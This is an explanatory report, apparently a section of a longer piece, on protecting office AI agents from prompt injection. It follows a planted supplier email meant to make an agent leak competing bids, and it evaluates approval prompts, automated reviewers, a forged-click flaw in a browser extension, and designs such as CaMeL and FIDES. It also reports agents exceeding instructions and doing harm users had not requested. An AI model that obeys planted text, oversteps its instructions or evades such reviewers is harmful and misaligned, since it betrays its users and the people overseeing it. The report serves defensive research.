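
| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed the same.

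Data from real use is consistent with this but is weaker evidence. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because nearly all the requests are harmless and a careful user would approve those too. Anthropic contrasts this with the plans Claude sometimes presents for approval before starting work, which users reject 39% of the time. This suggests that users do consider some approval requests, although they may reject a plan because they want a different result, not because they see a danger. Users' settings are clearer evidence of fatigue. At some point, 62% of users have either turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

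Anthropic published the study to support its decision to make auto mode the default. *Claude Code stops asking about most commands on Friday* (2026), a newsletter from The AI Marketing Collective, reports data from ScaleX in which people did better. The data come from a browser game where players approve or deny an AI agent's commands. Across 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed one threat in three. Players also blocked one harmless clean-up command 45% of the time.

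The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the people were doing different tasks. Players of the game know their job is to find threats, and they make about ten decisions in a run. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a programming task, and one bad request appeared among many good ones. An office worker is in the same position as the testers. But the players were volunteers under time pressure, and the game's author does not call it a study, so it gives only a rough idea of how well people can spot threats when they are looking for them.

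Maya might catch bad requests more or less often than the 13.6% rate in the study. She may do better because an email is easier to read than a shell command, and her agent may ask about two actions in a task instead of fifty. Her own company's bids are also at stake, whereas the testers had nothing to lose in a test environment. But the testers' command was clearly dangerous, while Maya is expecting a reply to go to the supplier. If the figures are in the second paragraph of a polite message about Thursday, she has to read that far to notice them. The study therefore supports the general claim that people who approve many routine requests miss most of the bad ones better than it supports any particular rate for office work.

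### Why three requests may be no safer than one

Suppose that Maya notices a bad request 20% of the time, an assumed figure. If an attack needs one approval, she stops it 20% of the time. If it needs three separate approvals and her chances of noticing are independent, the chance that she refuses at least one is

*1 − (1 − 0.2)³ = 0.488*, or about 49%.

Extra requests protect her less than the formula suggests, because it treats each request as a fresh chance to catch the attack, while habit makes her answers depend on each other. In an extreme case, one user in five reads every request and the other four read none. On average, these users catch an attack that triggers a single request 20% of the time. If the attack triggers three requests, the rate is still 20%, because the same four users miss all three. Real users fall somewhere between this case and the full independence that the formula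 assumes.

Asking for confirmation more often also makes users less likely to catch an attack at any one request. Anthropic's testers caught 17% of attacks early in a session but only 5% after 50 requests. With three independent chances to catch each attack, they would catch 43% at the first rate and 14% at the second. An "Always allow" button can remove the later chances, because one hurried click approves every later request for that tool.

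Maya's odds are worse if the outsider can make separate attempts. If each of three planted emails needs only one approval and she notices each bad request 20% of the time, the chance that she approves at least one is 1 − 0.2³, or more than 99%. This assumes that all three emails hijack her agent, which is unlikely with a well-defended model, but a confirmation step matters only for attacks that the model has failed to resist.

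### Did a person give the approval?

Approval protects the user only if the software can verify that a person gave it. In May 2026, the security company Manifold Security told Anthropic that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, could not always verify this. According to The Hacker News, another extension with access to Claude's website could imitate the user's click that starts a built-in task, and Claude for Chrome accepted the click as genuine. The nine tasks available this way included reading the user's mail, calendar and latest document. The other extension could not write its own instructions, because Anthropic had restricted it to those nine tasks after an earlier flaw.

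If the user had kept the setting that asks before acting, an approval box still appeared before Claude read anything, but with "Act without asking" selected, the task ran silently. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 when approval was required and 9.6 when it wasn't.

Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and then closed it, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem through the earlier report, which it was keeping open until a complete fix. It marked its internal record for that fix as resolved before 9 June, but The Hacker News unpacked the 7 July version of the extension and found that it still didn't check whether a click was real. There was no patch as of 14 July. Manifold's ratings also predate the current default in the extension's newer side panel, where the automated check now replaces most approval boxes.

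For any confirmation step, the program that asks for approval must receive the answer through a route that neither the agent nor other software can use. For example, an agent that can click on web pages should not be able to click "Allow" on its own request.

### Software as the reviewer

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, and it can work while the user is asleep. Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying that with auto mode, the risks of prompt injection and data theft are "far lower than the average human reviewer". But Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

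Claude Code's version works as follows:

1. A detector scans what tools return, such as a web page or a file, before the agent receives it. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the detector adds a warning to the agent's context.
2. When the agent makes a call that is not on the list of safe tools or an ordinary edit within the project, a language model decides whether to block it. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Only if that answer is to block does it consider the same material again, this time reasoning step by step.
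3. If the model still blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops it and turns to the user.

The reviewing model receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results so that planted text cannot reach the reviewer, and removes the agent's explanations so that a hijacked agent cannot use them to justify its action. In Maya's case, such a reviewer would have her request for a meeting, the call that opened the bids and the full text of the reply. It could conclude that a reply about a meeting doesn't need prices. But without the contents of the bids, it couldn't confirm that the figures came from them. If Maya had asked for help with the negotiation, the reviewer couldn't tell an invented counter-offer from a rival's real price.

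#### What the tests show

Anthropic measured the first stage alone and then both together:

| Test material | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage means that fewer harmless calls are blocked but more dangerous ones get through. In a session with 200 harmless calls, the first stage alone would block about 17, and both stages together about one. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate for dangerous calls "the honest number", but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

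In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took a request to tidy up a code change as agreement to overwrite the project's history. This weakness is a problem for office work, where the attacker's action often resembles the task the user set, such as Maya's request to write to the supplier.

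Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the reviewer by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a subset of these attacks that Anthropic never received, the strengthened reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

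Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, then tested complete agents with 72 indirect prompt injections, ten times each:

| Agent | Without an automated reviewer | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Latest Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero for Claude is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because the models resisted almost every attack without it. The Codex row is more informative. OpenAI's reviewer stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and let one in 17 attempts through. The comparison between the two companies is weaker. The test's designers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model and did not use either company's own browser extension, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

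Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those where users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference. Judging by the description, most of the harmful actions also appear to have been the agent's own mistakes rather than attacks by outsiders.

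Nearly all of this evidence comes from coding, where features such as version history and a clear boundary between private and public repositories help a reviewer. By default, Claude Code's reviewer treats only the current project as trusted. A mailbox has no comparable boundary, because much of its purpose is writing to outsiders. The monitor that missed most of the attacks on OpenClaw in the memory test was a different monitor facing a different attack, but its failure shows how hard it is to detect an attack when each action looks like normal office work.

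In an assistant with several agents, a specialised agent receives its task from the orchestrator, so a reviewer that watches only that agent would mistake the orchestrator's instructions for the user's. The Home agent that opened the windows would have passed such a review. Anthropic therefore has its reviewer check a task when one agent hands it to another, while the user's words are still available for comparison. The reviewer checks again when the work comes back, in case the second agent was hijacked by something it read, but can then only attach a warning.

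### What makes a confirmation worth having

The easiest improvement is to ask less often. If Maya's agent asks her to confirm only the reply and the calendar event, she gets two questions, both about actions that reach other people. Limiting the agent's permissions to the task also reduces the number of questions, because the agent doesn't need to ask about calls it cannot make.

Each question should then state the exact action. For an email, it should show every recipient, the full text and any attachments. For an invitation, it should show the guests and the event's description, and for a shared file, who will gain access and whether they can edit. "Send a reply to the supplier?" gives Maya little reason to refuse, because she already wanted to send one. The program could also list the files that the agent opened during the task. Maya would notice a folder of competing bids listed beside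 a message about a free slot on Thursday, so she would find out about the data collection before anything was sent.

Ordinary program code, not the model, should write the confirmation question. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automated reviewer because they might persuade it, and they might persuade a person too. A hijacked agent could describe the reply to Maya as a short note confirming the time. If the code copies the recipient and text from the tool call into the question, the agent can't replace them with that description.

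A delay or an undo helps with some kinds of harm. Users can restore a file from the bin, which is a good reason for Claude's browser extension to refuse permanent deletion. A ten-minute delay on outgoing mail gives Maya a chance to stop a message if something prompts her to check, but the disclosure can't be undone once the supplier has read the bids.

A second check by software helps most when it works differently from the first. In Anthropic's study, people refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check allowed, so their review would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. They also did worse on those commands than on the rest. A fixed rule may add more protection than a second opinion. Claude Code's reviewer, for example, is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. The user has to leave auto mode or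 carry out the action personally, which takes more thought than clicking "Allow".

A connector that can prepare drafts but not send them, like Unique's for Outlook, meets several of these conditions. Maya opens the draft in her own mail program, which displays the real recipient and the whole text, and sends it herself. She can still overlook a figure in a long message. She also loses some convenience, because a reply the agent writes overnight stays in her drafts until she comes to work.

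## Can an agent be built so that what it reads cannot direct what it does?

Confirmation steps and automated reviewers mostly act after the agent has read the planted text. Developers can also act earlier, either by making the agent less likely to follow planted text or by building it so that the text cannot reach the agent's tools.

### Defences that lower the odds

Training the model, scanning incoming text and marking outside content all aim to make hijacking less likely, and are often easy to add to an existing agent. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that these measures generally depend on what a model has learned, so they give no hard guarantee. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) cites 2025 experiments in which attackers who adapted to such defences beat many of them.

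A detector also has to let harmless mail through. If Maya receives 100 harmless messages a day and the detector flags 1% of them, it withholds about one a day. Making the detector more lenient reduces these errors but lets more attacks through.

Microsoft, like David C, advises designers to assume that a hijacked agent can do anything it could do for its user. A stronger design therefore has to limit what can happen after the email has hijacked the model.

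### One model reads, another acts

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and calls the tools, but never receives outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. If the quarantined model summarises an email, the program stores the summary under a name. The privileged model can use that name to have the summary displayed to the user without receiving its text.

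Jacob and colleagues trace the principle to a 2003 proposal for operating systems, in which a privileged process kept the sensitive functions and unprivileged processes could use those functions only through a narrow interface.

Complete separation is too strict for Maya's task, because a privileged model that learns nothing from the supplier's email can't know that Thursday suits him. Jacob and colleagues therefore let the quarantined model pass on information, but only as whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values or choices from a fixed list. None of these can hold a sentence, so none can hold an outsider's instruction. Their calendar agent does nearly the same job as Maya's:

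1. The user asks for a meeting with someone, and the agent emails that person. The privileged model can read and change the user's calendar.
2. When an answer arrives, the quarantined model reads the thread and returns a list of suggested times, each chosen from a fixed set of slots. It stores other details, such as the place, in a variable that the privileged model can't read.
3. The privileged model compares the times with the calendar and chooses to reply or to finish.
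4. To reply, it proposes new times, and a separate model, isolated from the quarantined one, writes the email.
5. To finish, it adds the meeting to the calendar, and the program copies the stored details into the event.

Suppose the supplier's email tells the agent to find the competing bids and quote them. The quarantined model may attempt to follow this instruction, but it has no tool for opening files and can only return values such as "Thursday 15:00". The model that writes the reply has neither the supplier's instructions nor the bids. The email can't make this agent search files, forward mail or delete other meetings, however persuasive the text is.

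Jacob and colleagues tested the design with GPT-4o on 100 pairs of simulated people. Every event description in the calendars contained a marker phrase. In the attack runs, the other person tried to obtain the user's calendar data. An attack counted as successful if the phrase appeared in any email from the user's agent.

| Design | Meetings arranged without a conflict, no attack | Calendar leaked under attack |
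|---|---|---|
| One model does everything | 90% | 63% |
| Separated models | 91% | 0% |

The design rules out the leak, so the test mainly confirms that the software worked as intended and that the separation did not hurt performance on this task. Finding zero leaks would normally be weak evidence, because the researchers used a single attack text.

Limiting what the agent received to numbers and categories reduced its performance more when a message's meaning didn't fit into them. A coding agent running on GPT-5.2 fixed 68.3% of bugs when it could read the bug reports, but 45.0% when a quarantined model read them and passed on only file positions and types of fault. The success rate of attacks on that agent fell from 98.9% to zero.

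### What a valid value can still do

A single time slot can't carry a command, but the supplier can falsely claim to be free only at times that suit him, and each counter-proposal tells him something about when Maya is free. A long list of slots could also hide a message. A week has 63 one-hour slots between 8:00 and 17:00, so five of them in a chosen order could encode about six letters. The privileged model would still have to decode the message and obey it, but Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent this.

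The stored meeting details are riskier because they are free text. They might include a false video call link, which Maya would find in her calendar. They might also include instructions. The privileged model doesn't read the details when it creates the event, but it does read the calendar, so it could read those instructions the next time Maya arranges a meeting. An outsider could also put text in the calendar directly by sending an invitation, as in the attacks on Gemini.

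The design treats the calendar as trusted, which would be unsafe for Maya. Her agent's developer could fix this by giving the privileged model only her free/busy times, which are a restricted type of data.

### CaMeL: a program written before the email is opened

A quarantined model can do harm without any tools if the agent acts on its answers. Suppose Maya asks her agent to send the meeting agenda to the address in the supplier's latest email. Under the original two-model pattern, the quarantined model reads the email and extracts the address. Text planted in the email could make it return someone else's address, and the privileged model would send the agenda there without ever having read the planted text.

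Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in 2025 and proposed CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", to deal with it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a very similar example. For Maya's request, it would work like this:

1. The privileged model receives her request and writes a short program in a restricted version of the language Python. The program gets the supplier's latest email, has the quarantined model extract an address, fetches the agenda and sends it to that address.
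2. An interpreter, the software that executes the program, runs it line by line. It labels each value with its source and the people who may read it.
3. The quarantined model extracts the address. Its answer must have the form of an email address, and it inherits the email's label because it came from the email.
4. Before the sending tool runs, a policy checks the labels of everything the program is about to give it.

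| Value | Where it came from | How the policy could treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the file | Maya's request | Trusted |
| Contents of the file | Maya's storage | Only permitted readers may receive them |
| Recipient's address | The supplier's email, through the quarantined model | Untrusted, unless it matches a contact Maya has approved |

If the address belongs to an approved contact who may read the agenda, the agent sends the file. Otherwise, it asks Maya. This works better than most confirmation steps because the agent asks only when a value is in doubt and can show her which one.

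Planted text requesting the bids fails because the program has no line that opens them, and the model that wrote the program never receives the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity: every tool call stays within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. A planted instruction meant to take effect at Maya's next message also fails, as long as it stays out of the privileged model's context. Outside data can still select among branches already in the program, such as booking Wednesday or Thursday.

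### FIDES: labels that spread

CaMeL commits to a program before it sees any data. FIDES, described by a Microsoft team in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), keeps the ordinary agent loop, so the planning model can choose each step after seeing the last result. FIDES protects the agent with information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and checks them wherever the data goes. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) cites work on this technique from 1976.

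FIDES gives data two labels. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted or an outsider could have influenced it. The confidentiality label can list everyone who may read the data. When the agent combines several pieces of data, the result is untrusted if any piece is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every piece may read the result.

Suppose Maya and her manager may read the bids, while Maya and the supplier may read the email thread. For a reply that draws on both, the permitted readers are

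*{Maya, manager} ∩ {Maya, supplier} = {Maya}*

Before the agent sends anything, a policy compares the recipients *R* with the permitted readers *S* and allows the call only if

*R ⊆ S*

The supplier is not in *S*, so the program blocks the reply, which permissions alone couldn't do. The block holds even if his text has completely hijacked the planning model, because the check depends on the labels and not on the model's reasoning.

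A second policy allows consequential actions, such as sending mail or changing a calendar, only if no untrusted data influenced them. It stops outside text from choosing the action, while the confidentiality policy limits what a hijacked agent can leak. A developer can relax the second policy for particular arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message body.

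These rules would cripple an ordinary agent, because opening one outside email would make its whole context untrusted. FIDES therefore puts any result with a stricter label than the current context into a variable. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool unread, have a quarantined model extract something from it, or open it and accept the stricter label. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the agent to check three emails and create an event if one of them requests a meeting:

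1. The agent fetches the emails, and their text goes into variables.
2. The quarantined model reports whether any email requests a meeting. It can answer only true or false.
3. The planning model opens that answer.
4. If the answer is true, the quarantined model extracts the details of the meeting into another variable.
5. The planning model passes the details to the calendar tool without reading them.

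The true-or-false answer is still untrusted, but it can carry only one bit of information. FIDES can record a value's type in its label, so a policy can accept a true-or-false answer where it would refuse free text.

The same exception could help with Maya's negotiation. She might allow the agent to tell the supplier whether a rival has offered better terms, but not the rival's price. She would need to limit the number of these answers, because ten yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one price among 1,024. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) points out that the tests of FIDES did not use this exception.

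The paper also notes that FIDES doesn't track how secrets influence which action the agent takes. If Maya's agent offered an early meeting only to the lowest bidder, the offer would reveal something about the bids, even though no figure left the account. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would prevent the agent from doing almost anything visible to outsiders after reading confidential data.

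### What FIDES cost in the AgentDojo tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025 with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, and the number of successful attacks across all four settings after the researchers corrected the benchmark's scoring by hand.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
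| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policy checks provide the security, since 21 attacks still got through when text was hidden in variables but the checks were off. Hiding the text helps the agent complete more tasks with the checks on. In Workspace, the office suite, enforcing policies on an ordinary agent halved the number of tasks it completed, while FIDES, which also hides text in variables, completed about a fifth fewer than the unprotected agent.

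FIDES interfered less with the agent's work when the model was better. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same policies. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, the lead was 16 points. Both models are now old, so these results are weak evidence of how much FIDES would interfere with an agent using a current model.

The zero needs some qualification. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would come from, while a company labelling its own data would have to guess. The corrected count also excludes some attacks that changed only the text of an answer, without causing a forbidden action or a leak. Such an attack could still give Maya a false account number.

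### A gap between protected agents

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, in a passage Willison quotes, but they designed it for a single agent. In 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues, including one of CaMeL's developers, found that the protection did not carry over to an assistant with an orchestrator and several specialised agents, the arrangement that Gemini used.

In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The orchestrator, the database agent and the notification agent each ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2. An attacker had planted text in the database. The database agent and the orchestrator treated it as untrusted data, and their plans didn't change. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary, including the planted text, into its instruction to the notification agent. That agent treated everything from the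 orchestrator as its user's request, so the text reached its planning model, which added a step to email the attacker.

The researchers call this boundary laundering. They ran the test without data policies, but policies would probably not have caught it, because the applicants' details lost their labels when they became part of an instruction. They also prove that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, every such system with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data has at least one request that lets outside text influence the plan. The proof doesn't mean that every request is dangerous.

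Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each handover between agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. That output has to be passed as a variable, which keeps its labels and which the receiving agent's planning model can't read.

To test it, they divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents, so that Workspace had one each for email, calendar and cloud storage. They ran 949 attacks on every combination of model and design:

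| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Running CaMeL separately in each agent stopped nearly all the attacks. About nine got through, all by boundary laundering. No attacks succeeded against unprotected GPT-5.5, mostly because the attacks were old. The same model did much worse on the newer benchmark that Anthropic reported. Tests like this can no longer show how much protection CaMeL adds to the strongest models.

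The loss of usefulness is clearer in AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for an orchestrator and four agents. Running CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models tested, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points with CaMeL in each agent and a further 0.85 with multi-CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the extra loss from multi-CaMeL modest, which is fair, but the total for these two models is still about 14 points.

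CaMeL's interpreter also has a known flaw, which multi-CaMeL inherits. The interpreter can leave a variable marked as trusted when its value depends on untrusted data but contains none of it, for instance when a program sets the variable only if an email mentions a price.

### When the instructions really are in the email

Sometimes Maya wants an email to direct the agent. If she asks it to do whatever her manager's latest message requests, a program written before the agent reads that message can't contain the right steps. Conseca's policies had the same problem. In the FIDES tests, many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES's policies blocked those tasks, as intended.

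Only 5% of AgentDojo's Workspace tasks depend on outside content in this way, compared with 44% in banking and 43% in Slack. The Workspace results may therefore be too favourable for someone whose work arrives by email.

Costa and colleagues suggest letting the quarantined model choose from a list of permitted tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. An email's sender could then select only a task on the list. The tasks would still need to be chosen carefully, because many attackers want the agent to forward emails.

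A fixed plan can also go wrong without an attacker. In some of the maintenance tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the orchestrator's program continued without adjusting for the difference. In Maya's case, the program might look for an address in the supplier's latest email when that email is an automatic holiday notice.

Some researchers accept these losses. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper whose designs constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". A company could build a good meeting scheduler this way, but not the general assistant that many users want.

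### Free text and false content

If Maya asks for a summary of the thread, a model has to read the thread. The quarantined model can write the summary and the program can show it to her, so planted text never reaches the planning model. But Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the text can still make the summary empty or misleading. If the agent sends that summary to one of Maya's colleagues, the colleague's agent will read it as a message from Maya, and it may arrive without the warning label.

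None of these designs checks whether a statement is true. Suppose the supplier writes that his company has a new bank account, and Maya asks her agent to update the payment details. The email contains no instruction to the agent, which simply does what Maya asked. A policy that requires a trusted account number would stop the update, but Maya would then have to find out whether the number is genuine, preferably by phoning someone she already knows at the supplier. Jacob and colleagues treat such deception as a separate problem from prompt injection, but concede that it can do harm.

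Hiding text can also lead the agent to a bad guess. In one FIDES test, the user wanted a new password if the account showed a suspicious transaction. The planning model had access to the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which were hidden in variables. It treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password. This broke no policy, because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

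### Who supplies the labels and policies?

Each guarantee depends on somebody assigning the labels correctly. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. A mail server can confirm that an email came from the supplier's domain, but not who is using his mailbox.

Labels also tend to become stricter as work goes on. If Maya's agent prepares a briefing from ten files, only people allowed to read all ten can receive it, and Maya may be the only one. Someone then has to decide that the briefing is safe to share, or the agent must ask for approval so often that she stops reading the requests.

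CaMeL's developers concede that users have to write and maintain security policies. Willison, who calls CaMeL the first credible mitigation that doesn't "just throw more AI at the problem", says that making ordinary users think about policies makes him deeply nervous, and he hopes for well-chosen defaults. An office could set some defaults centrally, such as a rule barring anyone outside the company from reading the purchasing department's files, but that rule would also block the contract Maya needs to send to the supplier.

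### From research to products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES was part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The feature is experimental, and developers have to switch it on. The announcement doesn't show that Microsoft 365 Copilot or any other office assistant uses FIDES. Microsoft says most agents in production rely on either a defensive prompt or a hand-written list of permitted actions.

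The released version hides untrusted tool results from the main model by default. If a developer turns this off, one untrusted message makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes that message from the context. If a call would break a policy, the program can block it or ask a person for approval, though Microsoft says these requests don't yet explain the labels in much detail.

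The announcement describes three levels of confidentiality, "public", "private" and "user identity". The design in the research paper could instead list individual readers. Three levels are too coarse for Maya, because her thread with the supplier and the competing bids are both private, but the supplier may see only the thread. If the sending tool accepts only public data, the agent can't quote the supplier's own email back to him without approval. If it also accepts private data, the label won't stop the agent from sending him the bids.

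Unlabeled tools are a more immediate risk, because the framework treats their results as trusted and public. Microsoft is considering the opposite default and has asked developers for their views. For now, if a developer connects Maya's calendar and forgets to label it, the planning model receives the text of every invitation as if it were trusted.
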